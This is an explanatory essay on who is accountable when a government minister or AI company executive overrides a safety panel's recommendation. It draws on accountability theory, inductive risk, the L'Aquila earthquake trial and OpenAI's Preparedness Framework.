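# Who is accountable when a government or AI company overrides a safety panel's recommendation

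## Advice, decision and accountability

Governments and companies that handle dangerous or poorly understood technology often ask specialists to assess the risk before they act. Such a safety panel may be a standing committee of outside scientists, an inspectorate or a group of the company's own staff. The panel recommends what to do, but someone else usually has the authority to decide. This decision-maker may be a minister, a chief executive or a board, and must also consider cost, speed, public benefit and competitors. An override is a decision that knowingly departs from all or part of the panel's recommendation.

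Suppose a panel at an AI company tests a new model, finds that its safeguards against misuse fail too often, and advises a three-month delay. The chief executive reads the advice but releases the model on the planned date. Some weeks later, a user does serious harm with it, of the kind the panel described. Who must answer for this, and to whom? Are they accountable for the harm, the release, or the choice to release against advice? Much the same questions arise when a minister overrides a drug safety committee.

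AI companies now face the question of who is accountable for overriding safety concerns. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article from November 2026, cites more than two dozen sources who see a dangerous and widening gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control. Daily Sabah's summary of the same reporting, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, says some employees fear that executives will put profit before safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company may slow or hold back releases even when that is costly, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. In the replies as reported, neither spokesperson named a person who would be accountable if the company released a model despite safety concerns.

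### What accountability consists of

Mark Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. People use the word loosely in the first sense to praise institutions they trust. A mechanism is an arrangement under which somebody can hold a person or institution to account. The second sense is the useful one here because an outsider can check whether such an arrangement exists.

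The standard definition of accountability as a mechanism comes from Bovens's 2007 paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which describes a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. In the example, the actor is the chief executive and one possible forum is the company's board. The relationship counts as accountability only if the chief executive is required to appear before the board, give reasons for the release as well as facts about it, and take questions. A voluntary account does not qualify. The board must also be able to form a judgment and act on it.

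Scholars disagree about the last of these conditions. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who also require the possibility of sanctions, because without it the actor is only providing information. He does not require the forum to use them. He prefers the word "consequences" because it covers more than punishment. Consequences can include a fine, a call for a minister's resignation, damaging publicity or a forum's veto of the decision. The forum does not have to impose them itself. For example, an audit office can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

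Research on AI has adopted the same structure. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) divides accountability into information, discussion and sanction, and adds that a forum may penalise an actor for how it gave or withheld information as well as for what the information shows. A board could therefore find the release defensible and still discipline a chief executive who hid the panel's advice.

The definition separates accountability from transparency, participation and control. A company that posts its panel's report on its website is being transparent, but posting the report doesn't entitle anyone in particular to question the company about it. Consulting the public before a decision is participation. Giving orders beforehand is control, a broader category that includes accountability as well as laws, budgets and direct instructions.

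Most decision-makers answer to more than one forum. Bovens lists at least five kinds: political (parliaments, voters, the press), legal (courts), administrative (auditors, inspectors, ombudsmen), professional (disciplinary bodies) and social (interest groups and clients, who often lack the power to judge or sanction). These forums ask for different information and apply different standards, so a court may clear a minister whom parliament condemns.

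A British parliamentary hearing in October 2026 shows how far a forum can hold AI companies to account. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* describes a select committee questioning executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI vice-president responsible for policy, said the company had scrapped the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because "We found it didn't refuse enough". The committee got an explanation, but the clearest consequence was publicity, which counts under Bovens's definition but is weak. Duff Gordon was also explaining a decision not to release a model, which is easier to defend than a decision to release one, and his "we" did not identify who in the company was responsible.

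### Cause, blame and liability

Accountability is easily confused with three other things, the first of which is causal responsibility. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, treats responsibility as having contributed to an outcome, and accountability as having to answer for it or face sanctions. A person can have one without the other. An engineer whose coding error broke the safeguard helped to cause the harm, yet may never have to answer to anyone outside the company. The chief executive has to explain the release even if the harm would have happened some other way.

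Blame is a finding of fault, but a forum may find that the actor was not at fault, and Bovens points out that forums often judge actors favourably. A chief executive who overrode the panel might satisfy the board, even after the harm, by showing that the delay would have left hospitals without a working system, that the evidence of misuse was weak and that the company had added monitoring. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewers should always judge the decision on what people knew at the time, and should check whether they disclosed the evidence and answered the warning in writing. Judging by results alone gives people a reason to avoid hard cases, as when a surgeon keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

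Legal liability is narrower still. It exists only where a court can apply a legal standard and order payment or punishment. Bovens writes that legal accountability is the least ambiguous kind because its standards are detailed, but its reliance on those standards means it misses conduct that no legal rule covers. He reported in 2007 that most Western countries accepted corporate liability in civil, administrative and even criminal law, while most European countries gave public bodies immunity from criminal liability. Thompson (2004) notes in *The Problem of Many Hands* that one official can be more responsible than another without owing a proportionate share of the compensation, so the size of a damages award does not measure fault.

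### The problem of many hands

The example so far has one chief executive making one decision, but real releases involve more people. If one team chose the tests, a manager shortened the panel's report, a product head set the date, and the board asked no questions, each can say the others were responsible.

When many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility for the outcome to any of them. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named this the problem of many hands. Turnover makes it worse, because committee members inherit rules they did not write and leave before their own take effect. An organisation's conduct then comes from what Bovens calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". *Follow the Norm* (2026), a study of the rationales that AI models produce, lists many hands among the barriers to accountability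 for AI.

According to Bovens, a forum can assign accountability in four ways. It can hold the organisation as a whole to account, so that it doesn't have to identify the individuals responsible. It can call the person at the top, as parliaments do with ministers, and leave the lower ranks to their superiors. It can hold every member accountable for the whole, which is workable for a small cabinet but unjust to a statistician who only processed the data. Or it can judge each person by what they actually contributed. Bovens finds the last approach the fairest, but it requires the forum to know who did what.

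Thompson objects to relying on the first two alone. If only the organisation is held accountable, everyone in it is equally guilty or equally excused. A leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers little, and the search for others who were responsible often stops there. His main example is the 9/11 Commission, which deliberately blamed no individual. One co-chair later said that a list of bad actors would have destroyed the commission. Thompson thinks this approach weakened the commission's proposed reforms. The commission reported that information "was not shared" but not who had failed to share it, so readers could not tell which office to redesign.

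In *Designing Responsibility*, a later chapter, Thompson (2017) reviews the excuses officials offer. On the usual view, a person is responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Three of the excuses bear directly on overrides.

The first excuse is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". Thompson rejects it because it is often true in organisations, so every possible replacement could use it in turn and nobody would be responsible. An AI company makes a version of this argument when it releases a model because a competitor is about to release a similar one.

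The second plea is ignorance. It fails if the ignorance was deliberate or negligent. It also fails if the executive foresaw that mistakes of that kind were likely, even without foreseeing the particular one. A written recommendation from a panel makes the plea very hard to sustain, which also gives a decision-maker who expects bad news a reason not to ask for the panel's advice.

The third is "I had no choice", which usually means the person disliked the available options. Thompson says regulators may have had to permit deep-water drilling but could have insisted that the oil companies spend more on safety.

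Describing the outcome precisely also helps to identify who is accountable. It may be that nobody caused "the environmental harm from the oil spill", even though a few identifiable people skipped the usual precautions on the well. Similarly, far fewer people contributed to "the release on 3 May without the second round of tests" than to "the harm from AI misuse".

Scholars dispute how deep the problem goes. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that claims about missing responsibility "in principle" are made too quickly and arise mainly from a problem of method. Thompson thinks investigators can trace much more responsibility to individuals than they usually try to. But he accepts that after a disaster, the faults of all the individuals added together still look small beside the damage. His remedy is to appoint named overseers who answer for the organisation's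 design, so that someone is accountable for the next failure. For an outsider, the philosophical dispute may matter less than the practical problem that the evidence about who contributed what is held inside the organisation.

### What a panel can do, and what it is asked

A panel's share of the decision depends on its powers. The weakest panels can only advise, and the decision-maker may ignore them without comment.

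Some advice requires a response from the decision-maker. Under the UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010), for example, the government should publicly give its reasons for a policy, particularly when the policy conflicts with scientific advice, and should not reject advice before it is published. A minister inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet its chair before the final decision. The wording is soft ("should", "normally"), and the principles cover independent advisers but not scientists employed by the government.

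A panel with the power to delay can hold an action for a fixed time or until it finishes its review. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something similar for AI. Each company would publish in advance which checks it must complete before the next major step, and an independent supervisor would verify that it had completed them.

A veto is the power to stop an action. Before a rocket launch, controllers poll each station, and a single "no-go" holds the countdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an outside supervisor to have a similar power over a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. Writing in October 2026, they could find no leading AI laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop any of its actions. Powers inside companies vary. At OpenAI, a staff group makes recommendations and a board committee can halt a release.

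A regulator can have strong powers and still not use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the Swiss financial regulator had voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over the bank, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023. Giving a safety panel a veto also shifts accountability to the panel, because it now makes decisions about releases. Somebody must be able to question it about the releases it blocked and the ones it let through.

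The question a panel is asked matters as much as its powers. A panel with a narrow remit judges whether a proposal is safe enough, while one with a wide remit weighs benefits, costs and alternatives to judge whether it is worth doing. The British principles imply a remit close to the narrow one, since they require advisers to recognise that science is only part of what government has to consider.

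The panel's remit determines what a minister has to explain when overriding it. Under a narrow remit, a minister can accept the panel's entire risk assessment and still proceed if they judge that the benefit justifies the risk. The minister then has to account for that trade-off. Under a wide remit, the panel has already made the trade-off, so a minister who departs from its advice has to explain why the panel weighed things wrongly. The distinction is imprecise, because deciding whether something is "safe enough" requires a judgment about acceptable risk. If nobody else has set that threshold, a panel with a narrow remit ends up choosing it.

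### How decision-makers set advice aside

Open refusal is only one of the ways in which a recommendation can fail to take effect.

| Way | What happens | What an outsider can later find |
|---|---|---|
| Open rejection | The decision-maker refuses the recommendation | The advice and the refusal; the reasons too, if there is a duty to explain |
| Partial acceptance | The decision-maker adopts some measures and drops others, for example adding a safeguard but keeping the date | Both texts, which the reader must compare to see what fell away |
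| Silence | The decision-maker acts and never replies | The advice and the date of the action, but no reasons |
| Narrowed question | Someone asks the panel about a smaller risk than the one at stake | A favourable opinion; only the terms of reference show the gap |
| Bypassed panel | The decision-maker does not ask, or classes the action as outside the panel's remit | Nothing from the panel; at most a note of the classification |
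| Replaced panel | The decision-maker dissolves or restaffs the panel and asks again | The departures and the new advice, with no need to state a connection |

Even the better entries in the last column depend on someone having written down the advice and kept it where a forum can obtain it.

Open rejection and partial acceptance are plainly overrides. Not responding is also an override if the decision-maker read the advice, which may be hard to prove. If the decision-maker narrows the panel's question or bypasses the panel, there is no recommendation to override, so a rule that covers only rejected advice does not apply. The British principles tell ministers how to treat advice they have received but do not require them to seek it. A strict duty to explain rejections could make silence, narrowed questions and bypassing the panel more attractive, because open rejection would become the most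 troublesome way to get the same result.

Rosenbacke and colleagues anticipate several of these routes, warning of review criteria so narrow that they exclude the real uncertainty, binding policies that staff routinely bypass, and supervisors whom the company can dismiss. They propose a record that starts well before the release. It would cover which evaluations the company ran, which incidents it classed as minor, and whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored each challenge. The company would have to write it before acting, because a later record of an objection is no evidence that the objection could have changed the outcome. A supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would see a summary naming who was responsible for the decision. The company could keep sensitive content secret, but not the record's existence.

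On its own, the record gives what they call answerability, meaning that someone has explained the decision, and they do not claim that this would be enough. They write that "the name is decoration" if no forum can order a correction, a remedy or a sanction after reading the record.

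## What an adviser answers for and what a decision-maker answers for

A record of an override names both the advisers and the person who overrode them. Panels can make mistakes too, although the decision-maker seems to be the only one with anything to explain when harm follows a panel's warning. Panels can miss dangers or exaggerate them, and they sometimes keep quiet while an official misreports their findings. When a decision-maker follows advice that turns out to be wrong, somebody will ask why the advisers should escape accountability.

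### When "I only advised" fails

Thompson (2004), in *The Responsibility of Advisers*, attacks most people's assumption that advisers have no responsibility for what others do with their advice. The chapter goes back to his 1983 article "Ascribing Responsibility to Advisers in Government". On the usual view, the official who made the decision takes the blame, unless the adviser deceived him or made an error the official could not have allowed for. Other societies went to the opposite extreme. When a Chinese emperor's decision turned out badly, the story goes, his ministers might lose their hearts or their feet.

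Thompson rejects three claims that would absolve advisers of moral responsibility, one based on cause, one on intention and one on the adviser's role. He thinks people who make these claims treat one feature of the relationship between adviser and official as the only test of responsibility, though each feature can still count in a fuller account. He discusses only one kind of adviser because he suspects that a general theory will have to be built up from studies of particular kinds.

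By Thompson's own test of cause, an adviser can be a cause of harm even though the decision-maker's free choice comes between the advice and the harm, so the appeal to cause does not always excuse the adviser. *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity* (Dobel 1988) quotes this "deliberately weak" test from a 1987 book. A person is a cause if the outcome would not have happened but for something they did or failed to do. Suppose the AI company's panel had missed the weakness in the safeguards and passed the model, and the chief executive had released it on that basis. The panel did not release the model, but the executive would have held it back if the panel had found the weakness. Both therefore caused the release, and neither can use the other as an excuse. If the executive would have released the model whatever the panel wrote, however, the panel's report did not cause the release under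 the same test.

Good intentions are an even weaker defence for the adviser. Nobody on the panel wanted the model to hurt anyone, but neither did the chief executive, and few people would accept that as a full defence from him. Intent does distinguish an honest mistake from a report that somebody slanted to get the result they wanted.

An adviser's appeal to their role is harder to dismiss, because their job is to answer the question and somebody else has the authority to act. If a toxicologist withheld her results until she approved of the policy, she would be taking a decision that belongs to a minister. But the role can't be the whole test, because whoever defined it may have done so badly. A panel asked to report on one small risk may find a much larger one outside its terms of reference. It may be the only body that knows about it, and not having been asked is then a poor excuse for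 saying nothing.

Responsibility also comes in degrees. Dobel lists several common intuitions that Thompson defends: people who fight a policy are less responsible for it than people who push it, and responsibility grows with resources, knowledge and access. People whose office required them to know or act are responsible too, even if they didn't. An overridden panel's written objection counts in its favour, but the panel also knew more about the danger than almost anyone else, which raises the question of what else it should have done.

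In Dobel's view, people who know of a wrong but lack the power to stop it should still try to persuade those who can. His example is Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force budget analyst who exposed cost overruns on the C-5A transport plane and carried on after his superiors harassed and transferred him. Dobel contrasts this with John Burke's view that officials should keep much more closely to their formal duties and ask whoever authorised them for clearer instructions. Burke has a point about safety panels, because advisers who go on fighting every decision they lose are trying to exercise a veto that nobody gave them. Raising an objection with the next body up, such as the board, is easier to defend than obstructing the release, because the decision stays with someone who has the authority to make it.

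Thompson says in *Restoring Responsibility* that decision-makers must acknowledge having made a decision and justify it to the people it significantly affects. They keep both duties when they follow advice, because following it is a choice, as it was for ministers who said they were "following the science" during the pandemic. Thompson adds that officials are also responsible for the conditions in which they make decisions. If a chief executive picked the panel's members, gave them four days and wrote their question, he has to answer for all of that, even if he does exactly what they recommend.

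### Can a panel supply only the facts?

A panel that has to say whether something is "safe enough" must judge how much risk is acceptable as well as supply facts. This makes it hard to divide accountability the way a narrow remit seems to, with the panel answering for the facts and the decision-maker for the values.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this is a problem for all of science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want far more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk is the risk of error in going from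 evidence to a conclusion.

Some simple algebra shows how much the values matter. Suppose a panel must call a model either safe or unsafe, and puts the probability that it is unsafe at *p*. Wrongly calling it safe costs *M* (a missed danger), and wrongly calling it unsafe costs *F* (a false alarm). The expected cost of saying "safe" is *pM*, and the expected cost of saying "unsafe" is (1 − *p*)*F*. So "safe" is the better answer only if

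*p* < *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If the panel thinks a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it should stop saying "safe" once *p*, the probability that the model is dangerous, reaches 10%. If it thinks a missed danger is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%. Two panels that both put *p* at 5% could give opposite verdicts on the same model, and a forum that asked only about their evidence would not learn why.

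Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to earlier stages of research. Scientists can also err when they choose a method, gather and classify data, or interpret the results, and those errors affect other people too. Her examples come from studies of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours could lead to unnecessary regulation, while leaving them out could lead to preventable cancers. People who test AI models have to make similar judgements, for example when a model completes most of a dangerous task and then makes an error that a competent user could fix.

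Scientists may not report whatever suits their values. *Values in Science*, Douglas's survey of the debate, covers arguments that separate an indirect role for values from a direct one. In the indirect role, values help set how much evidence is enough. In the direct role, they would count as reasons to believe the conclusion. A panel member may ask for strong evidence before calling a model safe, because people could die if she is wrong, but she may not overstate the failure rate to get a delay.

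### Reporting probabilities instead

The best-known reply is the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's 1956 paper *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. Jeffrey denied that scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. He also argued that no single threshold could be right for every decision a hypothesis affects, because the consequences of error differ from one decision to the next. On this view, the panel in the example should report "5%" and leave the company to decide whether that is tolerable.

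Rudner had anticipated this argument. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the evidence supports 5%, and must have decided that the evidence for that hypothesis was good enough. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that holding a degree of belief is different from accepting a statement about it. Gregor Betz argued instead, in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), that advisers can hedge their claims until they are beyond reasonable doubt. If "5%" is open to dispute, they can say "between 1% and 10%", or that they cannot rule the danger out. But a range wide enough to be beyond dispute may not help someone who has to decide soon.

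Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics of Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for people who advise governments. Part of her case is that advisers have to report their results in terms that may not match what they believe. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. Suppose an adviser's evidence supports any probability from 60% to 75%. The adviser can write "likely" and perhaps overstate the danger, or "more likely than not" and perhaps understate it. To choose, she has to consider which mistake would be worse.

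Jeffrey's proposal works better for safety panels than this exchange might suggest. A panel that publishes a probability, a range and its reasons leaves the choice of the main threshold to the decision-maker, and a forum can then question the decision-maker about that choice. The proposal fails for the choices that went into the number, because readers can't see them in the final figure. A panel can deal with many of these by reporting how the figure would change if it had classified the doubtful results the other way. If it writes only "safe" or "unsafe", it has made part of the decision itself, possibly without the decision-maker noticing, and should expect to answer for that part.

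### Describing evidence and recommending action

A panel that reports its probabilities in full still has to decide whether to recommend anything. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes four roles for experts and illustrates them with a visitor who asks where to eat. A "pure scientist" talks about nutrition and leaves the visitor to work out the rest. A "science arbiter" answers factual questions, such as which restaurants are nearby. An "issue advocate" narrows the choice by steering the visitor to one restaurant. An "honest broker of policy alternatives" keeps the choice open or widens it by handing over a guide to all the restaurants.

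Pielke accepts open advocacy as a normal part of democratic politics. He objects to what he calls stealth issue advocacy, in which experts push for one course of action while claiming only to report the science. How much harm this does depends on the setting. If a tornado is approaching and everyone in the room wants to live, a good forecast more or less settles what to do. On abortion, people disagree about values, and more data will not make them agree. A safety panel may see the question of whether to release an AI model on time as like the tornado case, while the chief executive, who has other things to weigh, may see it as like the abortion case.

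A safety panel that recommends a single action is an advocate in Pielke's terms. That role is acceptable as long as the panel's report separates the evidence from the recommendation. For example, a report might state that the chance of serious harm is 1% and that six more weeks of work would cut it to 0.2%, and then separately recommend waiting six weeks. A decision-maker may dispute either the evidence or the recommendation, and has different things to explain in each case.

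### One recommendation and three overrides

An example with invented figures shows how different the explanations are. An AI company has a model ready, and its panel estimates a 1% chance that releasing it would cause $10bn of harm. Six more weeks of work on the safeguards would cut that chance to 0.2%, reducing the expected harm from $100m to $20m, a benefit of $80m. The panel estimates that waiting would cost $50m, mostly in lost revenue. It advises the delay because the net benefit is $30m.

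The chief executive releases the model on time. The table shows three separate lines of reasoning, each of which would be enough.

| What the chief executive changes | Value of the delay | Cost of the delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the panel's own figures) | $80m | $50m | Delay is $30m better |
| Puts the initial chance of harm at 0.5% | $30m | $50m | Release is $20m better |
| Values speed at $100m | $80m | $100m | Release is $20m better |
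| Counts only the 40% of losses that the company would bear | $32m | $50m | Release is $18m better |

An executive who thinks the chance is 0.5% disagrees with the panel about the evidence. If the delay would still bring the chance down to 0.2%, it pays for itself when the initial chance is above 0.7%, so he needs good grounds for a lower figure. He might object that the extra work would also do less good if the starting risk is lower. If the work still cut his 0.5% by four-fifths, the delay would be worth $40m, which is still less than it costs. The appropriate forum is one that can check technical work, such as a second panel or a regulator with its own specialists. An ordinary board can ask whether he had any evidence of his own, but it probably can't judge whether 0.5% or 1% is the better estimate.

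The outcome will not show whose estimate was right either. If the harm happens, that is only weak evidence for the panel's figure, which made it just twice as probable as the executive's did. If it doesn't happen, we learn almost nothing, since both sides thought it probably wouldn't. This is one more reason to judge the executive on what he knew at the time. The forum should also question the panel. If the evidence supported anything from 0.4% to 1.5%, the delay was worth between $20m and $130m, and a panel that reported only "1%" had hidden most of the disagreement.

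The executive who values speed at $100m does not dispute the panel's view of the risk, but he has to justify the extra $50m. He might point to a competitor that is about to take the company's largest customers, or to hospitals that are waiting for the model. The panel has no special authority on the value of speed, and its own estimate of lost revenue may have been a guess. If the money belongs to the company, the board is the natural place for him to justify his figure. The board is less suitable if he relies on a benefit to the public, because directors have little reason to challenge an argument for early release. A public body should be able to test that claim. A minister who reasoned this way would answer to parliament.

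An executive who counts only the company's own losses can accept all of the panel's estimates and arithmetic and still release early, because he leaves out the $6bn of the $10bn that other people would lose. A board that looks after the company's interests may find nothing wrong with this, so internal approval means little. He has to answer to a forum that also acts for the people left out, such as a regulator or a legislature. A court could fill this role after the harm, and if the company expected to pay for all of the losses, the delay would be worth $80m to it and it would no longer have this reason to release early. The panel also made a value judgment when it chose to count everyone's losses equally.

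Smaller corrections can produce the same result. Suppose the executive puts the initial chance at 0.8%, values speed at $55m and counts 90% of the losses. Any one of these changes alone would leave delay as the better choice. Together they make delay worth $54m against a cost of $55m, so he releases the model. If he records only that he "weighed the risks against the benefits", no forum can tell what he changed, or which of the changes it is competent to judge. A useful record would put each of his figures next to the panel's.

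All of this treats a 1% chance of losing $10bn as equivalent to a certain loss of $100m. Many people would pay much more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, particularly one that kills people or bankrupts the company. An executive who applies a different attitude to risk from the panel's has made another value judgment, which belongs in the record with the others.

### The L'Aquila trial

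Italian courts spent years on whether advisers can go to prison for advice that precedes a disaster, a narrower question than whether they share responsibility for it. On 31 March 2009, after a series of small tremors around the city of L'Aquila, the government's Major Risks Commission met there to assess the threat. A week later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people. DW's *Italian court clears experts in quake trial* describes the disputed public reassurance that there was "no danger" because the small shocks were relieving seismic pressure. Relatives of the victims said it had persuaded many residents to stay in their homes.

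The science behind the reassurance was wrong. An earthquake's energy rises about 32-fold with each unit of magnitude, so it would take roughly 2,000 shocks like the magnitude 4.1 tremor of 30 March to release as much energy as the earthquake that followed. The reassurance came from Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the Civil Protection Department, which the commission advised. He presented it as the scientists' view.

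Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis together with three seismologists, a volcanologist and two seismic engineers. The indictment, reproduced in the Tribunale di L'Aquila's *Motivazione*, accused the seven of negligent cooperation with one another, which tied each man to what the others had done. According to Eos, a magazine for earth scientists, the charges covered 29 of the deaths and alleged that the men had assessed the risk poorly and falsely reassured the public. In October 2012 the judge, Marco Billi, convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecution had requested. In his 943 pages of reasons, the magazine Physics World reported, he faulted them for their "conscious and uncritical" part in a "media operation" ordered by Guido Bertolaso, the head of Civil Protection.

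The case depended on an unusual causal link, since the prosecution had to show that the reassurance changed what the victims did on the night of the earthquake. Galluccio (2014), in *Terremoto dell'Aquila e responsabilità penale*, treats this as a question of "psychic" causation, which is difficult to prove because it concerns what went on in someone's mind. Crispi (2018), in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, describes how the trial court used a model of social representations, a theory of how groups come to share beliefs, while the appeal court relied on generalisations from experience.

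Three days after the verdict, a committee of the Camera dei Deputati (2012), the lower house of Italy's parliament, held a hearing on it. One speaker identified three problems: how officials had communicated the risk, how the commission related to the civil protection system, and who was responsible. He added that the communication problem did not depend on how good the assessment had been. Parliament could look at how the advice reached the public, while a criminal court could only convict or acquit the defendants.

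In November 2014 three appeal judges acquitted the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to a suspended two-year term (Mackinnon 2014). They cleared him over 16 of the deaths but not the other 13, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* (2014). One would expect this split if the prosecution had to prove, for each death, that his words had made a difference. The public prosecutor, Romolo Como, complained that the result "puts all the blame on De Bernardinis and the civil protection".

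*Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated* (Cartlidge, 2015) reports that the appeal judges, in a 389-page explanation of their ruling, called the logic of the convictions "uncertain and fallacious" and found that the scientists could not be blamed for their risk analysis. Other scientists accused the judges of not understanding modern seismology. *Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six* notes that the two sides had also argued over whether informing the public was part of the experts' job, and over the experts' silence about the idea that small shocks discharge energy.

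Italy's Supreme Court of Cassation ended the criminal case on 20 November 2015, clearing the six experts and upholding the conviction of De Bernardinis (Cartlidge, 2015, *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good*). The court rejected appeals from both the attorney general and the victims' side, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, a statement by INGV, Italy's national geophysics institute. A later civil claim over students who died also failed. L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* (2024) reports that the judges in that case said the evidence did not support the theory that the experts, other than De Bernardinis, had set out to calm the population. The judges noted that De Bernardinis had contributed nothing scientific to the meeting.

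The Italian courts ended up treating the risk analysis and the public reassurance separately, and only the reassurance led to a lasting conviction. A scientific adviser who went on television and told people to stay at home could also find herself in much the same position as De Bernardinis. Italian lawyers have discussed the final judgment in terms of *colpa informativa*, or negligence in giving information, as in the round table *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2016). The rulings are about criminal negligence in one country, and do not settle whether the six had anything to answer for outside a courtroom. By Thompson's standard an omission can be a cause, so if a panel knows that an official is misreporting its view, and people may rely on what he says, it has good reason to correct him in public.

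At L'Aquila, De Bernardinis attributed a reassurance to the experts, but the courts did not hold the experts responsible for it. This was not an override, because he did not reject a recommendation to warn people. A rule requiring decision-makers to explain their overrides would not have exposed the misattribution, but a prompt public statement in the commission's own words might have.

Heavier penalties for advisers would also make them too quick to warn. Prosecutors are much more likely to charge a scientist over a disaster she missed than over an evacuation that turned out to be unnecessary. For her personally, *M* goes up and *F* stays the same, which gives her a reason to say "unsafe" on weaker evidence than the public interest would justify. Decision-makers who notice this will discount her warnings, including those she would have given without the heavier penalties.

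## Who can overrule safety advice inside AI companies

At an AI company, the people who give safety advice usually work for the person who can reject it. The company also writes the rules on who hears the advice and what happens to it afterwards. It publishes some of these rules in its safety framework, which describes how it tests models for severe risks and decides whether to train or release them. OpenAI's framework describes the steps from test result to release in detail.

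### How advice moves through OpenAI

OpenAI announced its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in December 2023. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) describes the original plan. A Preparedness team would test the most advanced models and write reports, the SAG would review the reports, leadership would decide, and the board could veto the decision. The plan allowed OpenAI to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower on a four-level scale.

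The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the ceiling with a judgement about safeguards. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI may release a model past the High threshold only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the Critical threshold also needs such safeguards during development. An executive who disagrees with the SAG can now accept every test result and still dispute what counts as sufficient, whereas under the old ceiling the executive would have had to dispute the model's rating.

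Before a release that the framework covers, OpenAI runs automated tests and sends the SAG a Capabilities Report on the results. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research, such as trials in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI also compiles a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could happen, the evidence that each safeguard works, the remaining risk and any weaknesses in the information. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose others.

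The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or their designee. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk and whether to release. OpenAI does not commit to publicly naming the designee, so an outsider might know that leadership approved a release but not who approved it.

Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. OpenAI says this is meant to combine continuity with fresh views, but a chief executive who disliked the group's advice could let the terms run out and appoint other people. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so a divided group can send leadership a single view. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decision and reasoning, but does not promise to record dissent.

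The SAG has final authority over a few matters. It approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. The power over coverage should make it harder for leadership to avoid the panel by calling a new model a minor update. However, leadership can also make decisions without the SAG's participation, because OpenAI did not want the group to be able to "filibuster". A deadline would have met the reasonable aim of stopping the panel from blocking a release by never finishing its review. OpenAI instead let leadership proceed without the SAG under any conditions, so leadership may act before the panel has made a recommendation.

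The SAG already makes some allowance for the company's interests in its advice. It tries to recommend measures that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, and it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If it recommends a six-week delay instead of a twelve-week one to limit disruption, an executive who rejects the six weeks as too disruptive may be counting that disruption twice.

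| Body at OpenAI | Who appoints it | What it can do | What the published rules require it to record or disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAG | The chief executive or a designee, for one year | Recommend; approve threat models; settle unclear coverage | Internal record of its decision and reasoning |
| Leadership (chief executive or designee) | The board appoints the chief executive, who picks any designee | Make all final decisions, with or without the SAG | Published reasoning for major releases, with redactions where necessary |
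| Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Review decisions, demand reports, halt a release | No specific duty |

### What a rejection leaves behind

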